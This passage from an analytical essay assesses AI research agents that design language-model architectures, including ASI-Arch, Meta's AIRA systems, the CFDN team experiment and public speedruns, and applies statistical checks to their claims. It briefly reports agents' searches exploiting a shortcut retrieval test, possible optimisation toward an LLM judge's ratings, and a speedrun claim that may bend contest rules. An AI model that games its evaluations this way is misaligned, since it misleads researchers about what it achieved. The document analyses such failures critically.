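Some changes did last. Gated layers such as SwiGLU, in which one calculation controls how much of another passes through, improved results without slowing the model. RMS normalisation, a simpler way of keeping a network's numbers in a stable range, made training better and faster. Both are small changes, and Gundlach and colleagues now count them among the standard parts of a modern transformer. Mixture-of-experts layers also lasted. They add many parameters but use only some of them for each token, so the number of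 operations stays about the same.

Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and a baseline of 1.2 billion parameters. They scored each model on 12 benchmarks and trained the baseline with three seeds to measure the noise, which had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. Six changes looked better than the baseline by more than twice that amount. But 19 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have a $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%, chance of producing at least one. After they corrected for this, two of the six were left.

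Zhao and colleagues then trained some of the models at 3 billion parameters. One of the two remaining changes, HybridNorm, broke down during training with all three seeds. The other, Softpick, which sets below-average attention weights to exactly zero, fell from first place to sixth among seven promising changes. All seven still beat the baseline, so results at the smaller size were a good guide to which changes would help, but not to which would help most. Primer's squaring, one of the seven, was ahead by 0.5 points at the smaller size and 0.9 at the larger. That makes it a plausible small gain from an automated search, though each figure comes from a single run.

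New optimisers have a similar record. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) retested some whose inventors had claimed large speed-ups. Their advantage shrank when the old optimiser was tuned just as carefully, and it shrank further in larger models.

### Gains that depend on scale

A small test can also understate an improvement. Gundlach and colleagues first removed or replaced individual parts of a small transformer, such as its normalisation or its optimiser, and measured how much more compute it then needed. For most parts, the increase was less than a factor of 2. They then trained three kinds of model at a series of sizes: a modern transformer, a transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM. The two transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the four improvements reduced the compute needed by about the same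 factor at every size. The LSTM improved more slowly. It needed about 8 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

Suppose the avoidable part of the prediction error falls as $C^{-\alpha}$ for the new design and as $C^{-\beta}$ for the old one, where $C$ is training compute. Setting the two errors equal gives the compute multiplier

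$$m(C) = k\,C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

for some constant $k$. If the new design has the larger exponent, its advantage keeps growing with $C$. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the 2023 budget on their trend for notable models, and estimated that an early transformer was 352 times as efficient as an LSTM at that budget. No single number can describe such an advantage.

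The estimated total gain from 2012 to 2023 is 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where successive gains add up, the switch from LSTM to transformer accounts for 72% of it, and a better division of compute between model size and data accounts for another 16%. Both changes help mainly in large runs, so 88% of the progress would hardly have been visible at small compute budgets.

These figures are uncertain, partly because they extrapolate from very small models across several orders of magnitude. A slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the multipliers considerably, though the two scale-dependent steps would still account for most of the total if the gap between the slopes changed by a quarter. Researchers have also spent far more effort on learning how to scale up transformers than LSTMs. Cunningham and colleagues consider it conclusively shown that past progress favoured large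 scales, but the evidence seems too weak to be conclusive.

Still, the formula shows how small-scale tests can mislead. A design that needs 25% more compute than the baseline at $10^{18}$ FLOP has $m = 0.8$. If the exponent is 0.25, the design would be 25 times as efficient as the baseline at $10^{24}$ FLOP, but a search that kept only designs that beat the baseline at the small size would have rejected it. With an exponent of −0.05, a 1.4-fold gain at the small size would become a loss at the large one, with $m = 0.7$. AttnRes, one of the changes that Zhao and colleagues tested, may be a design that improves with scale. It lost 6 points at 1.2 billion parameters, but its developers report benefits in a much larger model.

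Increasing scale can also cause a false alarm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that share the same design but use more compute every year. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but does not grow at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. If an agent's designs show ever larger multipliers over an old baseline, the cause may therefore be bigger training runs rather than better designs.

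### The best of a thousand equal designs

Noise becomes a bigger problem as searches get larger. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 designs that are all as good as the baseline, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Each design has a 99.93% chance of scoring less than 1.6 points above the baseline. The chance that all 1,000 do is $0.9993^{1000}$, or about one half. So the top-scoring design will typically appear about 1.6 points better than the baseline, even though none of the designs is better.

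| Equal designs tested | Average apparent lead of the best |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 | 1.9 points |

The winner's lead keeps growing, though slowly, as the number of designs increases. The false gains accumulate if each winner becomes the starting point for another round and the gains are added together. Ten rounds of 100 equally good designs, each compared with a new run of its parent, would show a total improvement of about 12.5 points without any real progress.

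Some of the differences between designs are real. The best of Yang and colleagues' 214 random designs was 0.53 points more accurate than the average. In a separate test, changing the seed moved a design's accuracy by 0.13 points on average, which suggests that noise made up roughly a quarter of the variance among the 214. If so, the best design would probably still be about 0.4 points above the average in a second run.

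Noise can also hide a real improvement. If one of the 1,000 designs really is 1 point better, it will come first only about one time in eight, because the luckiest of the others usually scores higher. But it will be in the top 50 nearly two times in three. Suppose the agent retrains those 50 with four new seeds each (200 more runs) and uses only the new scores. If all 50 are equal to the baseline, the best will now appear about 0.6 points better instead of 1.6. If one among them has a real 1-point advantage, it will usually win. Scoring the winner on one more set of runs would remove the remaining bias.

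### Checks on a claimed discovery

Each of these errors has a corresponding check.

| Check | How to carry it out | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Matched compute | Give both designs the same total training compute, and report size and speed | A larger model wins because it is larger |
| Equal tuning | Try as many settings for the baseline as for the new design, with the same training tricks | A better training procedure passes for a better design |
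| Repeated seeds | Train the baseline and the finalists several times | One lucky run decides the result |
| Fresh tests | Retrain the finalists and score them on data that played no part in choosing them | The best of many equal designs looks like a discovery |
| Random-search control | Test random designs from the same space with the same budget | The agent gets credit for a good search space |
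| Several model sizes | Measure the gain at three or more sizes and fit a curve | A gain vanishes at scale, or a great design fails a small test |

Researchers disagree about whether to tune each design separately. Narang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues mostly kept the settings fixed, because separate tuning would make it hard to tell a better design from better settings. But those settings were chosen for ordinary transformers, so unusual designs start at a disadvantage, which may be larger the more unusual they are. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each family of models. Giving every design an equal tuning budget seems the fairest compromise, though it takes more compute.

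Fresh tests should measure performance on real tasks as well as prediction error. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, one replacement for the usual attention formula had a prediction error only 2.4% above the baseline's but scored 16 points lower on the benchmarks. An agent that looked only at prediction error would have judged it nearly as good as the baseline.

A design can pass the other checks and still fail the random-search control. Such a design would be a real improvement, but anybody with the same computers could have found it by trying designs at random, so it would be little evidence of the agent's ability to invent.

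Many announcements will give only a best score. Readers can estimate the lead that luck alone would produce if they also know how many designs the search tried and how much the baseline varies between seeds. For Zhao and colleagues' 19 changes, the estimate is about 0.4 points, and Softpick was ahead by 0.9.

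## Controlled experiments: AI agents that design new architectures

Zoph and Le's controller chose from a list of options that people had written, whereas a research agent can read papers, think of a layer that isn't on any list, and write the code for it. Since 2025, several groups have let such agents design architectures, and two of them have published enough detail for others to check for the errors that inflated the results of earlier searches.

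Both of these studies concern linear attention. In the simplest version, the entries in the fixed-size table blur together as the text gets longer. DeltaNet, a human design, first looks up the new token's key, compares what the table returns with the value that belongs there, and writes only the difference:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The number $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. Later human-designed versions added gates, which are learned numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much the layer forgets, erases or lets through.

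### How ASI-Arch works

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built ASI-Arch, a system that rewrote DeltaNet 1,773 times. Each round involved a proposer, an engineer and an analyser, which shared a memory of all earlier rounds. These agents ran mainly on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1.

The proposer receives one parent design from the ten best so far and four others ranked 11 to 50. It also gets three notes from a library of about 150, which the team distilled from roughly 100 papers on linear attention. It then writes the code and the reason for the change in a single step, because a separate programmer might not implement the change as intended. A language model rejects proposals that are too similar to earlier ones. Another check tests the code for faults, such as a layer that has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict.

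The engineer trains the design, and a debugging agent repairs the code if it crashes. A monitor stops any run that takes too long to compile or trains at less than half the baseline's speed. The system also discards designs whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that such a model must have access to the answers.

The analyser compares the result with those of the parent and sibling designs, which often differ in only a few parts, and records what seems to have helped. The weaknesses it finds determine which three notes from the library the next proposer receives.

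A fitness score decides which designs become parents:

$$F = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + J\right]$$

The first two terms are the improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and benchmark accuracy. The function $\sigma$ compresses them so that very large values count for little extra. The third term, $J$, is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of the design's complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty.

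Basing a third of the score on ratings from a language model judge is risky. After about 900 designs, the two measured terms had flattened out, so the judge's ratings had more influence on which designs survived. Those ratings kept rising until the end, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that the designs were still improving. The ratings would also have risen if the system had learned to produce designs that the judge rates highly. There is also some reason to doubt the judge's scale, on which the team fixed DeltaNet at 5 out of 10 and Gated DeltaNet, a later improvement designed by humans, at 10. In the team's own largest test, Gated DeltaNet did worse than DeltaNet.

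### From 1,773 designs to five

| Stage | Designs | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored | 1,773 | 20 million | 1 billion |
| Passed the filters | 1,350 | 20 million | 1 billion |
| Tested at a larger size | about 150 | 340 million | 1 billion |
| Called state of the art | 105 | 340 million | 1 billion |
| Trained at the largest size | 5 | 1.3 billion | 15 billion |

The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, half of them for exploration. That is about 5.6 GPU-hours for each small design.

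The first test was easy, since three quarters of the small designs beat DeltaNet and passed the filters. The 105 designs described as "state of the art" also met a weaker standard than that phrase suggests. All of them had a lower loss and a higher average score than Gated DeltaNet when the team trained both at 340 million parameters, but the training used only one billion tokens. That is about three tokens per parameter, while a common rule of thumb is 20. Some of the 105 are near-duplicates that share a name.

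Scores at 20 million parameters were a poor guide to which designs were best at 340 million. HyenaMAFR had the highest benchmark score at 20 million, 4.1 points above Gated DeltaNet, but its lead was only 1.3 points at 340 million. The best design at 340 million led Gated DeltaNet by 2.5 points, but had led by only 0.4 points at 20 million. The smaller models answered 500 questions per benchmark, so their average score over seven benchmarks has a sampling error of about 0.8 points.

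The first version of the paper, from July 2025, was called *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the program that defeated the best human Go players. The new version drops AlphaGo from the title and adds experiments with models released since then. It keeps the original claim that more compute reliably brings more discoveries. Xu and colleagues base this claim on a plot of the number of state-of-the-art designs against the number of experiments, which is nearly a straight line.

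We would expect a straight line from a search that learns nothing. If each new design has a 6% chance of beating the same human design, which was the bar here, then 1,773 designs will yield about 105 successes at a steady rate. Showing that the search was getting better would require an upward curve, or discoveries that each beat the previous best. The count of 105 doesn't measure improvement, but the team did find lower losses and higher scores among its 50 best designs as the run went on, so there was some progress.

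### The gain at 1.3 billion parameters

The five finalists all send information along several parallel paths, some for nearby words and some for the distant past, with gates that control how much each path contributes. The best of them, FusionGatedFIRNet, averaged 0.97 points more than DeltaNet across 14 benchmarks. That is nearly three times the 0.34-point gain of Mamba2, a state-space model designed by humans.

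| Model | All 14 benchmarks | Eight used in the search | Six new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 51.04 | 55.76 | 44.74 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 50.46 | 55.09 | 44.28 |
| Mamba2 | 51.38 | 56.47 | 44.61 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 52.01 | 57.28 | 44.99 |
| Average of the five finalists | 51.60 | 56.53 | 45.03 |

The new benchmarks are the fairer test, because the search could not adapt to them. On these, FusionGatedFIRNet beat DeltaNet by 0.25 points, and the five finalists beat it by 0.29 on average. The finalists beat Mamba2 by 0.42 points on the new benchmarks but scored about the same as it on the old ones. One of the five had a lower overall average than Mamba2.

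All these differences are small compared with the noise. Scores on one of the new benchmarks, a reading test called QA4MRE, move in steps of 1/120, so it apparently has 120 questions. A score of 40% on that test has a sampling error of about 4.5 points, which alone adds an error of 0.32 points to an average of 14 benchmarks. Gated DeltaNet answered six fewer QA4MRE questions correctly than DeltaNet, which lowered its average by 0.36 points.

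Gated DeltaNet is a useful comparison because other researchers regard it as an improvement on DeltaNet. On the seven benchmarks the team used at both sizes, it was 0.9 points better than DeltaNet at 340 million parameters and 0.9 points worse at 1.3 billion. Either the improvement disappears with scale or a difference of nearly a point can arise by chance. Both possibilities weaken a claim that depends on a difference of 0.97 points, particularly when that figure comes from the best of five designs.

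The average of the five finalists, 0.56 points above DeltaNet, is a better estimate because nobody picked it for being high. The finalists' scores have a standard deviation of 0.34 points, which could be entirely noise. If DeltaNet's score is as noisy as a single finalist's, the average lead is about 1.5 standard errors, which is only suggestive.

The perplexity results are stronger evidence. All five finalists predicted Wikipedia text better than DeltaNet, with perplexities between 15.77 and 16.65 compared with 17.00. Perplexity averages over very many predictions, so chance affects it less than it affects a test of 120 questions. At a fixed number of training tokens, the agents probably improved on DeltaNet.

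But the changes added computation per token. The finalists took 21% to 48% longer than DeltaNet to train on the same text. When reading a prompt, they were barely more than half as fast, and their peak memory use was 42% to 99% higher. Mamba2 is also slower to train than DeltaNet, by 13%, and reads prompts at about the finalists' speed. Some of the difference may come from agent-written code that nobody has optimised for the hardware. Still, DeltaNet could have trained on considerably more text in the same time, and the team did not compare the models at equal training time.

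### Reruns and transfer

For the new version, Xu and colleagues ran the search twice more with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, and stopped each run after 120 results. The best designs had total scores of 2.52 and 2.43 out of 3, and the two runs improved at a similar pace, which shows that the search behaves consistently. The new runs do not confirm the gain at 1.3 billion parameters, because the team did not scale up the new designs and a third of the score still came from the language-model judge.

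In another rerun, GPT-5.5 compiled the library of research notes instead of the human team. The best score was 2.55, slightly above the 2.52 from the matching run with the human-compiled library. Preparing background knowledge, which had been the main human contribution to the search, may therefore be easy to automate, but one pair of runs isn't enough to confirm it.

The team also compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose program that evolves code. Both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and had 120 attempts. ASI-Arch produced a valid design in 37% of its attempts and OpenEvolve in 8%. ASI-Arch's best loss was 6.4% below DeltaNet's, compared with 0.9% for OpenEvolve. The same language model did far better with a memory, a library and a debugging agent built for the task, so the software around the model matters a lot.

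To test whether its findings transfer, ASI-Arch summarised its 105 best designs as general rules and applied them to three other kinds of layer at 340 million parameters. Mamba2, the best known of the three, gained 0.35 points, and HGRN2 gained 0.14, which is too small to be meaningful. GLA, a gated form of linear attention, gained 2.05 points, and its perplexity fell from 30.8 to 27.5. GLA had started with the lowest score, and the improved version only caught up with the other two. The rules seem to add to a weak design what better designs already have.

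*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi et al., 2026) extends the method to training data and reinforcement learning algorithms. It reports an average gain of 3.96 points from better data filtering, four times the headline gain from architecture. This fits the finding that data accounts for more of the progress in pretraining than model recipes do. For architecture, the paper reports the same 1,773 rounds, 105 designs and 0.97-point gain as ASI-Arch. These appear to be the same runs, so a forecaster should count them once.

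### Known blocks and new mechanisms at Meta

*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, separates two tasks that ASI-Arch combines. In the first, 11 agents in a system called AIRA-Compose arranged existing kinds of block into a network. The agents had 24 hours. They tested arrangements in models with millions of parameters and extrapolated the best to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

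The search produced 14 architectures. Some use only transformer parts, and others are hybrids that also include Mamba layers. At 1 billion parameters, the best transformer improved accuracy by 2.4% over Llama 3.2, Meta's standard transformer, and the best hybrid improved it by 3.8%. The designs also beat those found by Composer, an earlier automated search.

Pepe and colleagues report that one of their transformers "scales" 54% faster than Llama 3.2, and that one of their hybrids scales 23% faster than Nemotron-2, a human-designed hybrid. If these figures mean that the exponent linking compute to prediction error is larger by those percentages, the formula for scale-dependent gains gives the transformer a compute multiplier that grows as $C^{0.35}$. Its advantage would then more than double with every tenfold increase in compute, and the hybrid's would grow about 1.5-fold. Gains like these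 would be among the most valuable in the field, which is a reason for caution. Exponents fitted to small models are easily wrong, and only training runs well beyond 3 billion parameters could show that these advantages keep growing.

The second system, AIRA-Design, had 20 agents write new attention mechanisms from scratch. On the Long Range Arena, a set of tests with very long inputs, their best designs came within 2.3% of the best published human result at matching documents and within 2.6% at classifying text. In the same project, agents that arranged known parts beat their human baselines, but those baselines included Llama 3.2, a conservative design that Meta chose for a product.

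### A team of sixteen agents

The most careful and most recent of these experiments is described in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An et al., October 2026). The experiment used 16 research agents, all running on GPT-6 Astra. Each agent began with a profile of about 2,000 words on one field, such as Bayesian filtering, streaming algorithms or cache design. The agents started from Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a human design from 2026 with separate gates for erasing and writing.

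The team had 80 rounds. In each, one agent proposes a change and states what result would count against it. Two reviewer agents check the mathematics and the novelty, the author revises the proposal, and a different agent writes the code. After training, the author records what it learned, both in private notes and in a record that the whole team can read. A simple formula decides who goes next:

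$$A_i = \bar r_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N_i}}$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the average improvement that agent $i$ has contributed, $N_i$ is how many turns it has had, and $N$ is the team's total number of turns, with recent turns counting for more. The first term is larger for agents that have done well. The second is larger for agents that have had few turns, so the team doesn't abandon them after one bad result.

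The comparison between designs is much stricter than ASI-Arch's. Every candidate had the same training compute, about $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, so a design that needed more computation per token was trained on less text. A training step could take at most 1.2 times as long as GDN2's. The candidates had about 150 million parameters, and each received over a hundred times as much compute as one of ASI-Arch's small models. Of the 80 proposals, 63 completed training and evaluation.

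The winner, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), came from round 68. It keeps GDN2's table and adds a single vector that contributes the same amount to every lookup. The table and the vector together predict the value of each new token. The layer uses the error $\delta_t$ to correct the vector first, and the table then learns from what remains:

$$\delta_t^{\text{rem}} = \left(1 - \frac{c^2\beta_t}{\kappa_t}\right)\delta_t$$

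In this formula, $c$ is the weight of the vector, $\beta_t$ is the average strength of the erase gate, and $\kappa_t$ is a scaling factor close to 1. At the start of training, $c^2$ is 1/128, and the design keeps it below 1/8. The vector therefore takes less than 1% of the error at first and never more than about 16%. This small adjustment to a human design adds about 0.01% to the computation per token.

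Liu and colleagues then trained CFDN and three human designs at 1.3 billion parameters, again with equal compute. One of the human designs, KDA, is the linear layer in Kimi, a family of models from the company Moonshot.

| Parameters | Design | Training tokens (billions) | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | Common sense | Synthetic retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | Gated DeltaNet | 15.0 | 35.15 | 64.03 | 42.88 | 16.94 |
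| 150M | KDA | 14.8 | 34.63 | 56.64 | 41.94 | 22.03 |
| 150M | GDN2 | 13.5 | 34.93 | 54.74 | 43.60 | 25.79 |
| 150M | CFDN | 13.5 | 33.84 | 52.33 | 43.29 | 29.76 |
| 1.3B | Gated DeltaNet | 100.0 | 16.27 | 12.04 | 53.73 | 54.99 |
| 1.3B | KDA | 99.2 | 16.05 | 11.66 | 53.90 | 59.11 |
| 1.3B | GDN2 | 87.2 | 16.05 | 11.22 | 52.65 | 66.86 |
| 1.3B | CFDN | 87.2 | 15.74 | 11.04 | 54.53 | 67.29 |

At the larger size, CFDN ranks first in every column. It also ranks first at finding facts in real documents, a test the search did not use, scoring 33.41% compared with 33.17% for Gated DeltaNet and 32.52% for GDN2.

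CFDN's lead is more solid on some tests than on others. On common sense, it is 1.9 points ahead of GDN2, but much of that comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. GDN2 scored 56% on BoolQ, while always answering yes would score about 62%. Without BoolQ, CFDN leads GDN2 by 1.2 points and KDA by 0.3. The retrieval averages are nearly equal, but scores on individual tasks differ widely. In texts of 4,000 tokens, CFDN scored 32 points higher than GDN2 on one task and 15 points lower on another. The paper lists a single training seed, so nobody knows how much these figures would change in a second run.

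### What the new layer is worth

We can make a rough estimate of the compute multiplier from the table. GDN2's larger run used about 47 times as much compute as its small one, and its perplexity on WikiText fell from 34.93 to 16.05. On a logarithmic scale, that is a fall of 0.20 for every 2.7-fold increase in compute. CFDN's perplexity at the larger size is lower than GDN2's by 0.0195 on the same scale, so

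$$m \approx \exp\left(\frac{0.0195}{0.20}\right) \approx 1.10$$

The same calculation for LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, gives 1.04. At 150 million parameters, the two figures are 1.17 and 1.12. The advantage may therefore shrink with scale, though a straight line through two points exaggerates any decline, because loss usually falls more slowly in larger runs.

A multiplier between 1.04 and 1.10 equals about three to seven weeks of progress at Gundlach and colleagues' rate of 2.1-fold a year. That multiplier is smaller than the 1.2 that Amodei describes as common at the leading companies, but it leaves out the gains on common sense, which perplexity may not capture.

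With the same slope, the ASI-Arch finalists' average perplexity on WikiText corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.3, though this figure is only approximate because the slope comes from a different experiment. The finalists also took about 30% longer per token, which would cancel the gain if both designs had the same training time. CFDN's gain is smaller, but it remains after accounting for the new design's own computation. So the gain published in mid-2025 may not exist at equal training time, while the one published by October 2026 is small but probably real.

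Validating the four designs by training them at 1.3 billion parameters took about three times as much compute as training all 63 candidates in the search. This modestly supports the objection that a shortage of compute for tests would hold back automated research.

### How the search misled itself

The agents selected designs using a utility score, which averaged each design's improvements over GDN2 in text prediction, common sense and retrieval. The search used a simplified retrieval test in which the evaluator supplied the first token of the answer and then all the correct earlier tokens at every step, so the model only had to predict the next token. In the full test, the model had to write the answer itself.

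On the simplest retrieval task with 4,000 tokens of text, CFDN passed the shortcut test 98% of the time. On the full test, which required writing the answer, CFDN succeeded 1% of the time and GDN2 succeeded 19% of the time. Averaged over all tasks, CFDN led by 21 points on the shortcut test and 4 points on the full test.

The shortcut greatly affected the result because retrieval supplied roughly three quarters of CFDN's winning score of 1.04, as estimated from the utilities published for the four designs. This could happen without the agents cheating, since they kept what scored well and the test rewarded something slightly different from what the team wanted. In this instance the flawed test happened to lead to a good design. The failure disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters, where CFDN wrote the right answer in 99.6% of cases.

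Liu and colleagues also ran a search that optimized only for text prediction. The resulting design had a lower perplexity on LAMBADA, 46.4 compared with CFDN's 52.3, but it was worse on everything else. The result of a search thus depends heavily on the measure people choose for it.

### Did the organisation of the team help?

Three further searches each left out one feature of the team.

| Version | Best utility | Designs better than their parent |
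|---|---|---|
| Full team | 1.04 | 9 of 41 |
| No background in different fields | 0.54 | 12 of 42 |
| No private memory between rounds | 0.56 | 5 of 32 |
| Agents take fixed turns | 0.76 | 15 of 46 |

The full team found the best design, and Liu and colleagues conclude that each feature helps. The search without different backgrounds stopped improving after round 22, while the full team was still improving in round 68.

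In the last column, the full team's revisions improved on the earlier design 22% of the time, compared with 29% without the backgrounds and 33% with fixed turns. So the full team did not improve designs more reliably, but it had one very good result late in the search, mostly because of its score on the shortcut retrieval test. Each version was run only once, so one lucky design could account for the whole difference. The comparison would need several runs of each version before it could guide anyone building such a team.

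### Invention, recombination and tuning

An agent can improve a model by tuning numbers such as the learning rate or the width of a layer, by recombining known parts, or by inventing a new mechanism. The difference matters to forecasters because the largest gain of the past decade, from LSTM to transformer, required a new kind of network, and because good recombinations of a fixed set of parts will eventually run out.

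These experiments contain little tuning because the researchers prevented it. Liu and colleagues fixed the training settings for all designs, and ASI-Arch instructs its agents to make bold changes instead of "tweaks". *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) instructs its agents, which design image networks, to include at least one fundamentally new principle in every design, and forbids minor variations and tuning. Presumably agents tend to make small changes without such instructions.

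The agents mostly recombined existing ideas. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace every component of ASI-Arch's designs to its source. It attributed 51.7% to the human literature, 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10.1% to original ideas. Among the 105 best designs, the share from original ideas was only 6.6%, while the share from experiments rose to 44.8%. The best designs also relied on familiar parts, mainly gates and convolutions, and seldom used exotic ones such as mechanisms from physics. These percentages depend on one model's judgement of what counts as original, but if they are roughly right, original ideas were less likely than the others to end up in one of the best designs.

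CFDN's history shows recombination in more detail. An agent with a background in linear attention added the extra vector, following a paper by human researchers from the same year. The vector is the intercept of a regression, the constant added to every prediction. A second agent let the layer learn the point from which it measures keys. A third, with a background in adaptive filtering, rescaled the corrections. The next version corrected the table before the vector. It predicted text better but did worse on common sense and retrieval. After seeing these results, a fourth agent reversed the order, which produced CFDN.

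A statistician would recognise every step before the last. The reversal is more interesting because the agent worked it out from a disappointing experiment. That is ordinary good research, and people have improved this family of layers in the same way. Gated DeltaNet combined DeltaNet's correction with learned forgetting, KDA made the forgetting finer, and GDN2 separated erasing from writing. The agents added another step of about the same kind.

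It is hard to say whether the agents could take a larger step, because the experiments didn't allow it. ASI-Arch's instructions rule out ordinary attention because it uses too much compute, so under the same rules in 2016 it could not have produced the transformer. Liu and colleagues let agents change only the memory layer, within a network of fixed depth and width. Like Zoph and Le's controller, these agents worked within a limited space of designs, which was reasonable because similar designs are easier to compare.

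### The systems against the checks

The table applies the checks from the earlier searches to the three systems that tested their designs in large language models. A dash means the abstract of Pepe and colleagues does not cover that point.

| Check | ASI-Arch | AIRA-Compose | CFDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched compute | No: same tokens, but 21–48% more training time | – | Yes, with a 1.2-fold limit on step time |
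| Equal tuning | Same settings for all designs | – | Same settings for all designs |
| Repeated seeds | None reported for the finalists | – | One seed listed |
| Fresh tests | Six new benchmarks | Downstream tasks at 1B | Full benchmarks and real documents |
| Random-search control | None reported; compared with OpenEvolve | Compared with Composer's designs | None reported; compared with altered versions of the team |
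| Several model sizes | 20M, 340M, 1.3B | 350M, 1B, 3B | 150M, 1.3B |

Repeating runs with different random seeds would have taken the least compute of any additional check. Training CFDN and GDN2 four more times each at 150 million parameters would have taken eight runs, compared with the 63 in the search, and would have shown whether the difference in perplexity is larger than the variation between seeds.

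A random-search control is harder to define when agents write their own code, since random code doesn't run. One substitute would be to have the same language model propose designs without seeing any results, and to train the same number of designs. If the best of these did as well as CFDN, then CFDN's performance would be due to the language model's prior knowledge, and the 80 rounds of experiments, notes and reviews would have added nothing.

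## Public contests: agents against human records

In the controlled experiments, each team chose its own baseline, tests and when to stop. Public contests leave entrants fewer choices. The organisers fix the target in advance, other people have spent months trying to beat the current record, and anyone can rerun a winning entry. The dates of past records also show how quickly people made progress before agents entered. METR (2026) regards such contests as especially useful when the task resembles real AI research, such as training a language model.

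A new benchmark has no such history. According to METR, most benchmarks of AI research have no human baseline, or only the score that a person reached in 8 or 40 hours. An agent can beat that score and still fail to improve code that experts have already optimised heavily. If a benchmark is built from old results, models may also have memorised the answers. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), for example, has 19 tasks in which an agent gets the code of one contest record and must reproduce the next. A contest that is still running avoids this problem because nobody has published the next record yet.

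### The nanoGPT and CIFAR-10 speedruns

Most of the evidence about agents comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, which the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024. Entrants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and try to reach a loss of 3.28 (a perplexity of about 27) on unseen web text as quickly as possible. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets three rules. Entrants may not change the stream of training text or add compiler settings that save seconds but require long preparation, and they must supply enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that the average loss meets the target. They may change anything else, including the architecture, optimiser, training settings and code.

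The first record, set in May 2024, was 45 minutes. The time had fallen to about three minutes by February 2025, and record 78, set in March 2026, was 85.56 seconds.

| Record | Minutes before and after | Main change | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 → 31.4 | Tuned learning rate, new encoding of word positions | Settings and architecture |
| 3 | 31.4 → 24.9 | Muon, a new optimiser | Optimiser |
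| 5 | 22.3 → 15.2 | Squared activations, normalised queries and keys, new starting values | Mostly architecture |
| 6 | 15.2 → 13.1 | Muon's work spread over all GPUs | Code |
| 7 | 13.1 → 12.0 | Newer version of PyTorch, the programming library | Code |
| 9 | 10.8 → 8.2 | Extra connections that bypass layers | Mostly architecture |
| 12 | 7.2 → 5.03 | Attention over 64,000 tokens with a more flexible tool, instead of full attention over 1,024 | Architecture and code |
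| 14 | 4.66 → 4.41 | Extra embeddings mixed into the attention values | Architecture |
| 21 | 2.99 → 2.93 | Smaller batches of training text | Settings |

Among the first 21 records, those whose main change was architectural account for nearly 60% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. This figure is rough because many records combine several changes. Record 5 uses the squared activations that an automated search found for Primer in 2021.

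Later records also combine machine-learning ideas with engineering. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025 that saved roughly 28 seconds in total, 19 of them through machine-learning ideas and 9 through engineering. About 10 of the 19 seconds came from changes to the network, such as varying how far back attention reaches.

A gain on such a small model may not transfer to larger ones. Jordan concedes that some of the tricks, such as capping the network's output scores, are unlikely to work at large scale, but others have. When Jordan enlarged the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the largest GPT-2 on a common-sense test for $233, compared with $576 for the earlier reproduction. METR notes that Muon, which contestants invented for the speedrun, is now widely used. In a January 2026 note quoted by Willison (2026), Andrej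 Karpathy, the AI researcher behind nanochat, traced many of nanochat's improvements to the speedrun.

In the CIFAR-10 speedrun, contestants try to reach 94% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images in as little time as possible on a single A100 GPU. Several details of Muon came from experiments for this contest, so ideas can transfer from images to text. An AI system from the company Hiverge holds the newest acknowledged record. According to an August 2026 review by METR, it cut the time by about 23%, from 2.59 seconds to roughly 2.0. The contest has not acknowledged a later claim of 1.828 seconds, made with Anthropic's Fable, and METR warns that it may bend the rules. Neither gain is exceptionally large compared with past gains in the contest.

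### What an agent achieves for the money

A record set by an agent doesn't tell us much unless we know what it cost. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that includes the cost, the expenditure horizon. Let $h(x)$ be the improvement that people make on a problem for $x$ dollars, and $a(x)$ the improvement that an agent makes from the same starting point. The agent's budget includes both its language model and the GPUs for its experiments. If the agent leads at small budgets and people overtake it later, the horizon is the budget at which the two curves cross:

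$$X = \max\{x > 0 : a(x) \ge h(x)\}$$

An agent that never leads has a horizon of zero.

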